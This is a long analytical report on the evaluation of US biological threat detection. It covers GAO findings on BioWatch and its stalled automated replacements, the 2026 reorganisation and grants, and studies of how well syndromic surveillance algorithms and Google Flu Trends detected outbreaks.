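In 2004, a National Research Council committee proposed a way to reduce these doubts. Where it is safe, testers would run live organisms and harmless substitutes through the same equipment, changing one factor at a time. They would then test the substitutes in more realistic settings. Comparing the results would let them estimate how the whole system would perform against a live agent in the field. The committee recommended substitutes made from killed strains of closely related organisms, which testers can use outside a sealed chamber.

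DHS said it had based its tests on this approach, but GAO found that the test of the whole chain had not used the recommended strains. A Navy centre had also shown that the equipment could detect a harmless substitute in open air, but the team did not vary and independently measure the amount released in a way that would let it estimate sensitivity. GAO accepted that DHS could not avoid some of these limits, but thought more systematic testing could have reduced others.

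DHS agreed to all of GAO's recommendations but rejected some of the findings behind them. It said that its preferred measure already linked test results to the size of attacks, that its models used real measurements and that it understood the uncertainties well enough. It promised to gather the uncertainties into a single document by April 2016, but gave no date for setting the requirements. DHS also wrote that "each hour gained in detection translates into lives saved", but in Sandia's modelling, faster detection saved few extra lives for some agents.

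### What twelve years without an attack can show

BioWatch's operating record contains no direct evidence about its sensitivity because there was no attack to detect. A network able to detect every attack and one able to detect none would both have gone twelve years without a true alarm. Persons told the Los Angeles Times, "You can't claim it works", but the record does not prove that BioWatch fails, either.

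The record provides far more evidence about false alarms, because every day without an attack is a test for them. The 1 in 18,000 estimate above is therefore a fairly good measure of the false positive rate before the tests changed. Because none of the 149 alarms was real, one can also be about 95% confident that the true share of real alarms was below 2%. That is consistent with the 1 in 2,400 calculated for the invented network, but also with much lower figures, and the record is too small to show which is closer.

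Twelve years without an attack are also weak evidence of how often attacks happen. That record is compatible with an average as high as one attack every four years, by the same kind of calculation, and with one every thousand years. It is also weak evidence that BioWatch deters attackers, because if attacks came once a century on average with no network at all, a twelve-year period would pass without one about 89% of the time. GAO left deterrence out of its review because it considered it too difficult to assess meaningfully.

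The absence of alarms is also weak evidence that no attack took place, because the requirements and tests needed to estimate the network's chance of detecting one are missing.

### BioWatch in 2026

GAO has since closed its main recommendation as not implemented. It had asked DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until the department had set performance requirements, assessed the network against them and fully accounted for the uncertainties. DHS sponsored workshops and commissioned assessments from several national laboratories, but GAO judged that these did not meet the recommendation's intent. DHS had planned to address the recommendation through a replacement for BioWatch, but then postponed decisions on that programme.

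GAO closed as implemented a second recommendation, on using better testing practices for future upgrades. DHS had changed its rules so that testing happens earlier, and in 2018 it cancelled one proposed enhancement after an end-to-end trial using harmless substitutes for pathogens. By GAO's account, DHS has become better at deciding what not to buy, but the performance of its existing equipment remains uncertain. However, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), testimony to Congress, reported that DHS had rewritten its guide to assessing new technology but had not yet shown that it made those assessments before key purchasing decisions.

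The offices running BioWatch have changed more than its equipment. The programme began in DHS's research arm and moved to the department's Office of Health Affairs in 2007. It later passed to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which DHS set up in 2018 and which no longer exists. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reported in May that the 2026 DHS spending act had dispersed that office's staff, money and work around the department and replaced its assistant secretary with a civil service coordinator. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, described the closure as the one major concession the administration won in a law that otherwise rejected many of its proposals. Its account drew on a report that the Congressional Research Service (2026) updated in August.

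The office's former head had argued against closing it in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* and called its team small but vital. Coyle thought some of the moves made sense, such as giving radiation scanners to the border agency that uses them, but expected the work to lose influence without an assistant secretary. He also pointed out that the statute still describes the old office, and wanted Congress to rewrite the law and hold hearings.

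BioWatch moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the fourth organisation to run it. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), a notice FEMA issued in July, offered state and local bodies $35 million in up to 40 awards, for work that could run until July 2031. An earlier notice, numbered under the old office, had offered $10 million and closed in May. The July grants pay for field staff, vehicles, sites and, in some areas, laboratory work, so they cover only part of the programme's cost. The network is about the size it was in 2015, with more than 600 collectors in over 30 areas, and staff collect the samples by hand every day.

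FEMA will judge the grant holders on nine listed measures, including how much of the time collectors run, how many operators have training and how many filters reach the laboratory on time. None of them concerns detection. This is partly reasonable, since people who change filters can't control what a laboratory finds, and BioWatch checks its laboratories separately. But a city could meet every target in its grant without anyone learning whether the network would detect an attack.

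The argument over BioWatch became public again in November 2026, 25 years after the anthrax letters. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, quotes a New York Times article of 11 November, which reported that the equipment had never had a significant update and that attempts to replace it had ended for lack of funding. The founder of a company that develops faster detectors told the newspaper that good technology "just languishes", a view in which he has a commercial interest.

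Al Mauroni, who has followed US biological defence for two decades, called the article's headline click-bait and objected to judging the country's preparedness by its air detectors. He agreed that BioWatch was obviously flawed. He said DHS had failed to persuade Congress to pay for improvements and could not test what companies offered. Yet by his account nobody wanted to shut the network down, because it might one day detect a real attack, and whoever had closed it would be blamed if an attack went undetected.

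Lack of money explains only part of this history. DHS cancelled the automated replacement for BioWatch in 2014 after concluding that the advantages did not justify the cost. It also said the enhancement it dropped in 2018 was neither technically feasible nor affordable. More funding would not have fixed a design that did not work, although it might have paid for the tests that GAO wanted.

Wilkinson reported in September that Julie Brewer, a senior official in DHS's research arm, had promised "large investments" in biosurveillance, with new staff, more test sites and partnerships with industry. Some critics would rather replace BioWatch. In 2015 Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University who works on bioterrorism policy, told the Los Angeles Times that the correct solution was "to start afresh". A new network would face the same difficulty unless DHS first decided what it had to detect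 and how reliably. Without those requirements, officials could not show that it was better than BioWatch.

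## Trials of automated replacements for BioWatch

DHS has tried three times to automate BioWatch. Generation-3 was a self-contained machine that would have collected samples and done the laboratory work. The Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme would have added sensors to the existing collectors. Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) would have added machine learning to the sensors. None of them replaced the filters that staff still change by hand, so the public evidence comes from trials, cost studies and audits. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), an audit of BD21, contains much of this evidence and also explains why the two earlier efforts ended.

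### Generation-3

DHS began work on this "lab-in-a-box" in 2003, the year it launched BioWatch. The machine would test the air every four to six hours, fast enough to be useful in crowded indoor places such as stations. DHS also expected to save money, because nobody would have to fetch filters or process them by hand.

GAO's 2015 audit described system crashes during a 2008 trial in New York, along with malfunctions attributed to traffic emissions and dust from trains. A lab-in-a-box has to do the same chemistry as a laboratory, but without a clean room or technicians nearby, wherever the air needs watching.

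DHS approved the purchase of Generation-3 in October 2009 and tested it in 2010 and 2011. The candidate machine fell far short of the sensitivity that DHS had originally required. GAO also found fault with the requirement. Officials had chosen it to see how far the technology could go, without working out how sensitive a detector had to be to protect the public, so DHS could not tell how much the shortfall mattered. The revised target had the same flaw, because DHS based it on what it believed the existing network could do, and nobody had tied that network's performance to a goal either.

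DHS had also set the target before writing a concept of operations, the document that describes who will use a system and how. Writing one is meant to get officials, engineers and local users to agree on what they need and can afford. Without that agreement, changing the target looked suspicious. After the cancellation, DHS recognised that it should have explained its flexible approach to testing, so that nobody would think it was adjusting requirements to suit the manufacturer. A 2011 assessment also warned that users might not trust the system unless DHS demonstrated that its network was secure.

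The cost estimates did not show the expected savings either. Assuming 600 collectors, the manual system costs about $390 a test at one test a day ($85 million a year) and about $310 at three tests a day ($205 million). The hypothetical automated system, at $96 million a year, would have cost between $55 and $75 a test. Automation would therefore save money for a department that wanted many tests a day, but for one that needed only a single daily test it would cost $11 million a year more, not counting the purchase of the machines.

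In September 2012 GAO advised DHS to reconsider both its need for Generation-3 and the alternatives. GAO had found that DHS approved the purchase without comparing a complete set of alternatives or weighing costs against benefits. DHS commissioned the comparison from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, received it in December 2013 and cancelled the programme in April 2014. Currie (2022), a GAO director, said in his Senate testimony *Biodefense* that the analysis "did not confirm an overwhelming benefit" that would justify a complete change of technology.

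The cancellation is weak evidence that automated detection cannot work, because DHS decided only that one design was not worth its price on the evidence it had in 2014. Experts who spoke to GAO the following year still considered PCR, the laboratory method BioWatch uses, the most mature technology for an automated detector.

### The trigger programme

The Biodetection Technology Enhancement programme was a smaller step. Sampling accounts for most of BioWatch's delay, so DHS wanted to collect a sample only when there was a reason to. A sensor called a "trigger" would monitor the air continuously and react to particles that might be biological. A collector would then take a short sample, someone would test it on the spot, and a laboratory would check the result. DHS planned to use equipment already on the market.

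DHS agreed to GAO's 2015 advice against early upgrades, but it still went ahead with a demonstration of the triggers and an analysis of alternatives.

The triggers raised too many false alarms. They run all day in cities, where pollen, soil and diesel exhaust are common and can all produce a signal like that of a dangerous microbe.

In the hypothetical network of 600 detectors, daily laboratory tests gave about 22 false positives a year. If automated triggers with the same 99.99% specificity tested the air every ten minutes instead, the network would run 31.5 million tests a year and produce about 3,150 false alerts, or nearly nine a day. Limiting call-outs to one a month in each of 30 cities would require a false-alert rate of no more than one in about 88,000 tests. In practice, false alerts would cluster, since a cloud of pollen lasts longer than ten minutes, so crews would make fewer separate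 trips than these figures suggest. They would still make far more than BioWatch ever required, since its laboratories raised about one alarm a month nationwide.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which assessed the demonstration independently, found that preparing and analysing samples on site was impractical. It concluded that DHS could save money by dropping this step and lose nothing, because a laboratory would still have to confirm the result before any drastic action. That argument is strong for handing out drugs but weaker for closing a building's air intakes, which an engineer could do after an on-site positive, hours before the laboratory finished.

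DHS cancelled the programme in September 2018 because of its cost and false alarms. GAO, often critical of DHS's purchasing, credited the demonstration with letting the department end it early.

### BD21

DHS started BD21 in 2019, this time intending to replace BioWatch altogether. It classed BD21 among its largest purchases, those expected to cost at least $1 billion over their lifetime. The design kept the trigger devices but used them only as sensors. An algorithm would combine their readings with weather and other data, learn what was normal for each place and determine what was unusual.

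GAO describes the planned chain of events as follows:

1. The algorithm detects a departure from the normal background and sends an alert.
2. The alert starts an air collector and calls out first responders.
3. The responders test the collector's filter on site. If the test suggests a dangerous agent, they take low-consequence actions, such as sealing a building's ventilation, holding back traffic and keeping people out of the area.
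4. A laboratory tests the filter. Only if it confirms the agent do public health officials move to high-consequence actions, such as giving out medicine.

DHS hoped to complete the chain in 4 to 9 hours, compared with 12 to 36 for BioWatch. GAO also set BD21 beside the trigger programme in more detail, and the figures here, all planned times, come mostly from that comparison:

| Step | BioWatch | Trigger programme | BD21 |
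|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a sample is ready | up to 24 hours | under 1 hour | under 1 hour |
| Earliest protective action | after laboratory confirmation | about 1½ hours | about 1½ hours |
| Laboratory work | up to 8 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | up to 36 hours | under 9 hours | under 6 hours |

The two newer designs, the trigger programme and BD21, have the same timings until the sample reaches the laboratory. Machine learning was meant to make this quick sequence tolerable in BD21 by removing most of the false alerts, not to make it faster.

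### Why BD21 staged its response

BD21's software could start a collector and summon responders, but the responders would decide whether to close the air intakes, and officials would decide about medicine. This is more cautious than the automatic ventilation changes that a National Research Council committee described in 2005. Under the threshold rule, a single laboratory alarm in the invented network was enough to justify changing the ventilation, because the threshold was only 1 in 50,000.

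An alert from a continuously running sensor is much weaker evidence. With 3,150 false alerts a year and one real event a century, about 1 alert in 350,000 would be real. Changing the ventilation after every alert would cost about $3.2 million a year for an expected benefit of $450,000. If an on-site test wrongly confirmed 1 in 100 false alerts and caught 9 in 10 real events, and its errors were independent of the algorithm's, about 1 in 3,900 confirmed alerts would be real. Even this mediocre test would therefore justify changing the ventilation, but not evacuating a station, which would require about 1 in 100 confirmed alerts to be real.

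DHS's category of low-consequence actions is rather broad for this purpose. One on-site result might justify shutting an air intake but not closing a busy station to the public, which has far greater consequences.

At workshops in 2019, local first responders and public health staff told DHS that on-site biological testing was complicated and that the tester's skill could affect the error rate. They could not tell whether the command centre would be federal or local, or who would make the first assessment of an anomaly. That assessment is the main human decision early in the process, and the plan had not yet assigned it to anyone.

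### Teaching an algorithm what normal air looks like

To build its algorithms, the BD21 team first collected readings outdoors in 12 parts of the country during 2019. It then added simulated releases to the readings and split the data into training and test sets. Some of the algorithms learned from data in which the team had labelled the background and the simulated threats, while others received unlabelled data. The team tested a second algorithm on readings from a single outdoor location, and late in 2020 it began collecting indoor data for a third.

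The tests had to use simulated attacks because nobody has recordings of real attacks on a city, so a good score partly depends on how realistic the simulations are. DHS planned to follow up with tests in a sealed chamber.

Variation in background air was also a problem. Johns Hopkins's plan for developing the technology called for data from enough places, seasons and weather conditions for the algorithm to work well in all of them. DHS intended to label every reading with its time and place, so that an algorithm for one environment would not be trained on readings from another. This is sensible, but it requires collecting data and checking performance again wherever the system is used.

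In the conceptual design, the algorithm would have flagged unusual readings for a human analyst to investigate, and the analyst's verdicts would have gone back into the training data. Nearly every flagged reading would have been harmless, so the algorithm would seldom, if ever, have learned from a real attack. Officials at MIT Lincoln Laboratory told GAO that they also preferred to have experts, rather than an automated process, evaluate the sensor data. Someone has to notice, for example, that strange readings came from a day when a technician was servicing the machine.

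GAO's main finding was that nobody had ever developed and used such algorithms to detect biological agents in a civilian city. The Defense Department was working on a similar tool for military units, and both its officials and BD21's said the technology could take years to develop. GAO considered it too early to know whether the algorithm would reduce false alarms. BD21 planned to compare false alarms from the sensors' original software and the new algorithm in the same environment, a test GAO thought necessary. DHS does not appear to have published a result.

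### Running the algorithm beside daily sampling

In its final form, BD21 would have saved laboratory costs by collecting and testing a sample only after an alert. Detection would then have depended entirely on the algorithm, because without an alert nobody would test anything. For the first version, DHS therefore planned to keep collecting air continuously and taking a sample to the laboratory every day, as BioWatch does. Officials wanted to judge the algorithm against an established method and let local agencies gain confidence in it before relying on it alone. This was the most prudent part of the plan, although it gave up the savings at first.

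Such a trial measures false alarms well. If the algorithm sends alerts on 40 days in a year and the laboratory finds nothing on any of them, local officials learn roughly how many call-outs to expect. Like BioWatch's own record, the trial provides very little evidence of sensitivity to a real release, because there would almost certainly be no attack to detect. Years of agreement with the laboratory could build confidence without adding much of this evidence, which would have to come from simulated attacks and chamber tests. DHS would have to decide in advance what score was good enough.

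In a November 2020 draft, the Institute for Defense Analyses compared possible versions of BD21. Every option showed a positive return on investment. Those that kept continuous collection and added alerts always had the lowest expected casualties, which supported DHS's cautious first version. But the institute warned that all its results depended on an algorithm that existed only as a limited prototype. It also saw a risk that local agencies would find alert-only collection unacceptable because of the money and staff time that false alerts would take up. The positive returns are therefore better read as estimates of BD21's value if it worked than as evidence that it would. DHS decided to start with indoor sites.

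### How BD21 stalled

BD21's schedule was ambitious, given that its own officials expected the technology to need long research. DHS planned to decide by October 2021 whether to begin development, and in early 2025 whether to deploy the system fully. Officials defended the pace by noting how long they had known about BioWatch's shortcomings. They also said that BD21 might go no further if they could not show a realistic path to meeting its requirements.

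Before the 2021 decision, the programme was supposed to assess whether each technology was ready. GAO compared DHS's guide for these assessments with eight practices that GAO recommends. The guide met four, partly met three and did not meet the last because it did not explain how to ensure that assessors were independent. Independence mattered because the people running BD21 had a strong interest in a favourable answer. By May 2022, according to GAO's *Biodefense*, DHS had corrected the guide but had not acted on the recommendation to apply it to BD21 before deciding.

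Few public sources describe what happened next. Currie told the Senate in February 2022 that DHS was still considering BD21 as of January. At some point after the 2021 audit, the department's under secretary for management paused the programme until DHS had assessed its capabilities. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that Gary Rasicot, then acting head of the office that ran the programme, told a Senate panel about the pause. Defense Daily's *Back To The Drawing Board For U.S. Bio-Threat Detection, Commission Recommends* reported that a bipartisan commission considered BioWatch a failure and thought the attempts to replace it, including BD21, had failed or were failing.

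In 2024, GAO still described BD21 as one of the efforts the office oversaw. BD21 has not replaced any part of BioWatch, but DHS does not seem to have announced its end, so "stalled" is a safer description than "cancelled".

### The 2026 plans

DHS returned to the problem this year with a spring request to industry that listed lessons from earlier detection efforts. The first was to reduce false positives and the work they cause. The list also refers to "timeliness of detection and validation (e.g., sensitivity)", which conflates a system's speed with how many real events it catches. The two need separate targets because, as the trigger programme's history shows, a very fast detector can still be wrong most of the time.

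DHS asked suppliers how often their products raise false alarms or miss real events, whether anyone had tested them in the field, and how they communicate uncertainty to decision-makers. It was also interested in software whose decisions staff can trace and explain. The request sets no minimum performance, which is normal for market research, but GAO has been asking for such minimums since 2015. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, linked the renewed urgency to large events, including this summer's World Cup and the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

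Julie Brewer promised "large investments" in September, but no total has been published. The new staff would start the initiative in her directorate's advanced research agency, and research roadmaps would follow. She said the directorate had been developing its plans with Congress and the White House. Wilkinson reported that DHS's research leaders wanted companies to go beyond incremental improvements. The department has already tried both a complete change of technology, in Generation-3, and an incremental one, in the trigger programme. Both ended partly because the benefits did not justify the cost.

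DHS's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Overview* requests $754 million for all of the research directorate's work, which covers much more than biology. It would also move BioWatch to its fifth home, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects computer networks and critical infrastructure. DHS compared the request with stopgap funding for 2026, so the request may predate the decision to give BioWatch to FEMA.

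The most concrete step so far is a prize competition. *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026), the government's page for entrants, invited algorithms that can find known, novel and unknown threats in metagenomic data from environmental samples. Entries opened on 8 September and closed on 14 October. DHS's announcement calls these "super intelligence" algorithms, but the published rules require no more than good pattern recognition.

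DHS named eight finalists on 17 November. Three are teams from Rice, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Los Angeles. The other five are companies: Aptive Resources, Convergent Animal & Human, Corvandi, Turing Biosciences and Valthos. According to Newsroom America, each finalist receives up to $10,000 and is now developing and demonstrating its algorithm. Up to three will advance to the final stage and receive as much as $75,000 each, and the winner can earn $450,000. The prizes total $999,990, roughly what BioWatch cost to run for four days in 2015.

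BD21's algorithm would have monitored particles in the air and raised an alert within minutes, without identifying what they were. The entries in the prize competition will instead read genetic sequences, which carry far more information about what is in a sample but are available only after the sample has been collected and sequenced. An algorithm that does well on a set of sequence data will not by itself provide the collectors, the sequencing machines or the speed, and Generation-3 and the trigger programme had much of their trouble with these.

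DHS has not announced any test results from the competition. To judge whether the finalists' algorithms would be useful in a city, testers would need to count false alarms on ordinary urban samples as well as the threats the algorithms find, since false alarms helped to end the trigger programme.

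## Simulations and field evaluations of syndromic surveillance

Syndromic surveillance is easier to evaluate than BioWatch because natural outbreaks give the software something real to detect. Some researchers add simulated outbreaks to a data stream and count how many the software detects. Others follow up a working system's alerts and count how many mattered.

### How an outbreak algorithm works

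An outbreak algorithm estimates how many cases to expect, sets a threshold above that number and flags any day or week when the count exceeds the threshold. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) write in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* that methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected count.

C1, one of the simplest algorithms, looks only at the past week. Terry, Ostrowsky and Huang describe in *Should We Be Worried?* how Westchester County, just north of New York City, used it in 2003. The software flagged a day if its visits exceeded the average of the previous seven days by three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies. If hospitals recorded 31, 38, 35, 33, 40, 29 and 39 visits for vomiting over the past seven days, the average is 35 and the standard deviation is about 4.2. The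 threshold is then 35 + 3 × 4.2, or about 47.6, so the software would flag 48 visits but not 47.

An algorithm that compares today's count only with the past week's average can flag an ordinary busy Monday as an outbreak. A slowly growing outbreak also raises that average. A variant, C2, reduces this effect by leaving the two most recent days out of the average. Regression models use much more history. One that researchers tested in Seattle was fitted to three years of visits and adjusted separately for the day of the week, the month, holidays and the long-term trend. It then calculated the probability that chance alone would produce a count as high as today's.

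### Simulated outbreaks

Bédubourg and Le Strat compared 21 outbreak-detection algorithms on artificial weekly data. They generated twelve-year series of case counts in 42 patterns that differed in how seasonal, erratic and large the counts were. They then inserted outbreaks of various sizes, some in the earlier years and one in the last 49 weeks for the algorithms to find. Because they had placed the outbreaks themselves, they knew which alarms were right.

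The false positive rate, here the share of weeks that an algorithm flagged when there was no outbreak, ranged from 0.7% to 59.9%. The paper's text gives the share of outbreaks detected as 43.3% to 88.7%, although its results table has no method above 84.4%. These six methods cover most of the range:

| Method | False positive rate | Outbreaks detected | Share of flagged weeks that were in an outbreak |
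|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Periodic Poisson regression | 3.3% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| Bayes 2 | 9.4% | 80.8% | 25.0% |
| CUSUM with regression | 44.2% | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| OutbreakP | 59.9% | 70.4% | 6.5% |

The first two methods missed more than half of the outbreaks. CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from one week to the next, found most of them, but a department using it to watch 100 data series would get about 44 false alarms a week. OutbreakP was nearly useless in this test because outbreaks took up 6.5% of the weeks it flagged, almost the same as their 6.2% share of all weeks.

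CUSUM's 84.4% detection rate overstates its performance because the researchers counted an outbreak as detected if an alarm came at any point during it. By that measure, an algorithm that flagged 44% of weeks at random would detect a two-week outbreak 69% of the time. One version of CUSUM found nearly twice as many outbreaks as the improved Farrington method, but it raised forty times as many false alarms and was only about half a day faster on average (1.16 weeks compared with 1.23).

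The algorithms also raised more false alarms than intended. Eight of them were set to flag 0.5% of ordinary weeks but flagged between 0.7% and 8.5%. One reason is that case counts can rise for years, for example because a hospital is getting busier, and a method that ignores the trend keeps flagging weeks as abnormal. False positives were 2.75 times as common in series with such a trend. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that no method was good enough to monitor a large surveillance system reliably, and that researchers should try combining several.

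In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added simulated outbreaks to real counts from nine emergency departments in the Seattle area, because artificial data may be tidier than real data. They copied the shapes of historical epidemics, including the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and measles in the Netherlands, and varied the size and length to produce 310 outbreaks. They added each outbreak to the counts for four kinds of illness, on 183 different start dates, and set all six detection methods to raise one alert every hundred days on average.

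The best method, the regression model with adjustments for weekdays and holidays, detected 54% of the outbreaks, while the other five detected between 34% and 45%. Outbreaks were harder to detect when the illness was already common, because the same number of extra patients stands out less. The regression model found 85% of the outbreaks when hospitals normally saw about two such patients a day but only 28% when they saw about sixty.

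All six methods did best with large, sudden jumps, which Jackson and colleagues thought an observant doctor would probably notice anyway. Software would be most useful for modest or gradual rises, but none of the six detected those reliably. The longest outbreaks sometimes seemed easier to detect than shorter ones, but only because they allowed more time for an alert to occur by chance. An algorithm that raises an alert one day in a hundred, whether or not there is an outbreak, has more than a one-in-four chance of raising at least one during a 32-day outbreak.

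A department could detect more outbreaks by accepting more alerts. Earlier studies had mostly allowed one alert every 20 to 33 days, but Jackson and colleagues thought that alerts that frequent would make staff less likely to follow up on each one.

### What simulated outbreaks leave out

A simulated outbreak adds extra patients who arrive on schedule, with the expected symptoms, at a hospital that reports them. Real patients may stay at home, call a helpline or buy something at a pharmacy, and a nurse may record their symptoms in an unexpected way. Jackson and colleagues did not model these possibilities.

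In *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) simulated an epidemic in England. They then estimated how many of the sick would seek care, how many would go to a provider that reports its data, and how many of those the staff would record under the expected symptom. The first figure is very uncertain. For pandemic flu, their estimates of the share of people who would call the national telephone line ranged from 0.25% to 10%.

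The simulation used low, middle and high values, which produced a range of detection probabilities instead of one misleadingly exact figure. It still required assuming that people with flu and people with a waterborne stomach infection would seek care equally quickly, which seems unlikely.

Simulations also end at the alarm, so they leave out how staff decide whether to believe it, call a hospital or wait another day. This makes them more useful for ranking algorithms on the same data than for predicting how many outbreaks a health department will catch.

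### Following up real alerts

Few studies have measured how often alerts from working syndromic surveillance systems point to real problems. *What is the Value of a Positive Syndromic Surveillance Signal?* pointed out this gap and set out to measure the positive predictive value of one system's signals for naturally occurring illness. Several health departments have published counts of this kind, and New York City's are the most detailed.

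Balter, Weiss and colleagues, in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, reviewed all 236 signals for vomiting or diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. Of the 98 that covered the whole city, 73 came during the yearly norovirus and rotavirus outbreaks. The team also thought a rise in diarrhoea after the August 2003 blackout was real. The other 138 signals pointed to clusters at particular hospitals or in particular neighbourhoods, and investigators linked none of them to an outbreak.

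Over the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had learned about in other ways. The software detected none of them. In 36, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In some of the others, patients went to hospitals that did not yet send data, or arrived over several weeks. In two outbreaks, patients arrived together and staff logged them under a label such as "school incident", which the software could not match to a symptom.

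The team reran the analysis for one of the missed outbreaks, at a school where 150 children fell ill and 65 of them went to the same hospital. With that hospital's data added, the software flagged the neighbourhood. But the cluster ranked only 25th of 138 by the number of extra patients, so staff would probably have ignored it. In any case, a doctor at the hospital had reported the outbreak on the day it happened. Analysing school-age children separately would have produced a stronger signal, but daily analyses for four age groups and three symptom combinations would have added 296 signals a year.

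Staff could also take weeks to find the cause of a correct signal. Over two days in February 2004, the city recorded 1,803 visits for vomiting against an expected 1,487. Staff sent 20 specimen kits to clinics and received samples from ten children. Five of the samples were tested for viruses, and four were positive for norovirus. The results arrived about six weeks after the investigation began, when outbreaks in schools and restaurants had already suggested the same cause.

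Westchester's software raised 59 signals in its first nine months. None revealed a reportable disease or other event that doctors and laboratories would have missed. Some signals came from errors in classifying patients' complaints. The software searched for "hot" and "temp" to find people with a fever, but those terms also matched "gunshot" and "attempted suicide". It also counted symptoms that some hospitals had recorded as absent, such as "denies fever". Because three complaints were sometimes enough for a signal, a few such errors could cause a false alarm. Staff corrected the search terms over time. Nine people spent a total of about three hours a week following up signals, which was manageable for a local health department.

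In North Carolina, the software produced far more signals than staff could read. Samoff, Waller and colleagues (2012), in *Integration of Syndromic Surveillance Data into Public Health Practice*, counted 14,858 signals from emergency departments in 2009. Staff reviewed 25% of them and acted on 4%, though the action could be as little as monitoring the situation. About one in six of the reviewed signals led to action, so some of the unread ones may well have mattered. The state's poison centre produced only 961 signals, of which staff reviewed 82% and acted on 21%.

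In England, staff assess each alarm by a formal procedure and record their decision. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, analysed records of 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015. Every day the software checks more than 12,000 data series and raises about 100 alarms. Staff judged that about one alarm in a thousand needed public health action and another six in a thousand needed watching. The 2018 framework by many of the same researchers gives 0.8% as the share that led to action, close to the two categories combined.

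Studies of other systems report higher shares. *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers* covers reception centres in Austria, and *Estimating the Effectiveness of Early Control Measures through School Absenteeism Surveillance* covers rural schools in Hubei, China. *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* covers clinics, schools and pharmacies in two Chinese provinces, and *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* covers Yemen.

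| System | Signals | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2013–15 | 67,505 | needed public health action | 0.1% |
| North Carolina emergency departments, 2009 | 14,858 | led to any action | 4% |
| Austrian reception centres, 2015–18 | 405 | became an alert | 6% |
| Hubei schools, 2012–14 | 52 | matched a verified outbreak | 8% |
| Two Chinese provinces, 15 months | 40 | matched a confirmed outbreak | 13% |
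| Yemen, 2013 | 2,075 | staff verified the alert as true | 75% |

### What counts as a true event

The share of alerts that count as true depends heavily on the definition. In Yemen, staff verified 1,561 alerts (75%) as true, but confirmed only six of them as outbreaks, which is 0.3% of all alerts. In 2017 the system sent 126,555 alerts, of which staff verified 95%, and it detected five outbreaks. Counting only outbreaks understates the system's performance, because thousands of alerts can belong to one large epidemic, such as the cholera that Yemen suffered that year. Counting every verified alert overstates it if the aim is to find something new.

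*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis, pooled results from several countries' systems and found an average positive predictive value of 36%. Individual estimates ranged from 6% to 95%, with the highest from text-message systems like Yemen's. An average of such different measures is a poor guide to what any one department should expect.

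To evaluate a laboratory test, researchers need to know which patients have the disease and which tested positive. To evaluate a syndromic surveillance system in the same way, they need a list of every event it should have detected. Morbey, Smith and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agency that ran England's service, explain in *Evaluating multi-purpose syndromic surveillance systems* (2021) why that list is so hard to draw up. A food poisoning outbreak may have a clear start and end, but a flu season does not. Laboratories don't confirm rises in hay fever. The dates of a heatwave are known, but it is hard to establish independently how many people the heat made ill.

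Some autumn rises in breathing problems match nothing in the laboratory reports and may be real outbreaks that nobody identified. Counting them as false alarms may unfairly lower a system's score, so Jackson and colleagues fixed an alert rate instead of claiming to know the false positive rate.

Lists of known outbreaks also come from doctors, laboratories and schools, so they can show which of those outbreaks the software missed but not whether it found any that other people missed. New York and Westchester investigated signals to look for such outbreaks. Apart from the yearly norovirus and rotavirus outbreaks, the only event they found was New York's citywide rise in diarrhoea after the 2003 blackout, which prompted a health alert to doctors. Their investigations were limited, though. By the time New York's staff followed up a signal, most patients had gone home, and emergency departments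 seldom test people with stomach illness. Some of the signals that staff could not explain may have been real outbreaks.

Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006), in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, sorted 63 evaluations by how they dealt with this problem. Some only described the alarms. Others defined an outbreak by a statistical rule, asked experts to judge each case, or simulated the outbreaks. Each approach has a weakness; for example, experts disagree, and a fixed rule can miss small outbreaks. They recommended combining several approaches.

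### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, did well in early tests but later became inaccurate. CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness took a week or two to appear, and people with flu often search the web before they see a doctor. Google's engineers therefore compared 50 million common search terms with CDC's past figures and kept 45 that rose and fell with them. The resulting estimates closely matched CDC's and lagged by only about a day.

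In the spring of 2009, a new strain caused a flu pandemic outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, underestimated it. With so many search terms to choose from and only a few winters of data, some will match flu levels by coincidence or because people search for them in winter. Google revised the model that autumn, but it later overestimated flu. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, its estimate was about double CDC's. In Science in 2014, David Lazer and three colleagues reported that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. Projecting CDC's two-week-old figures forward was more accurate.

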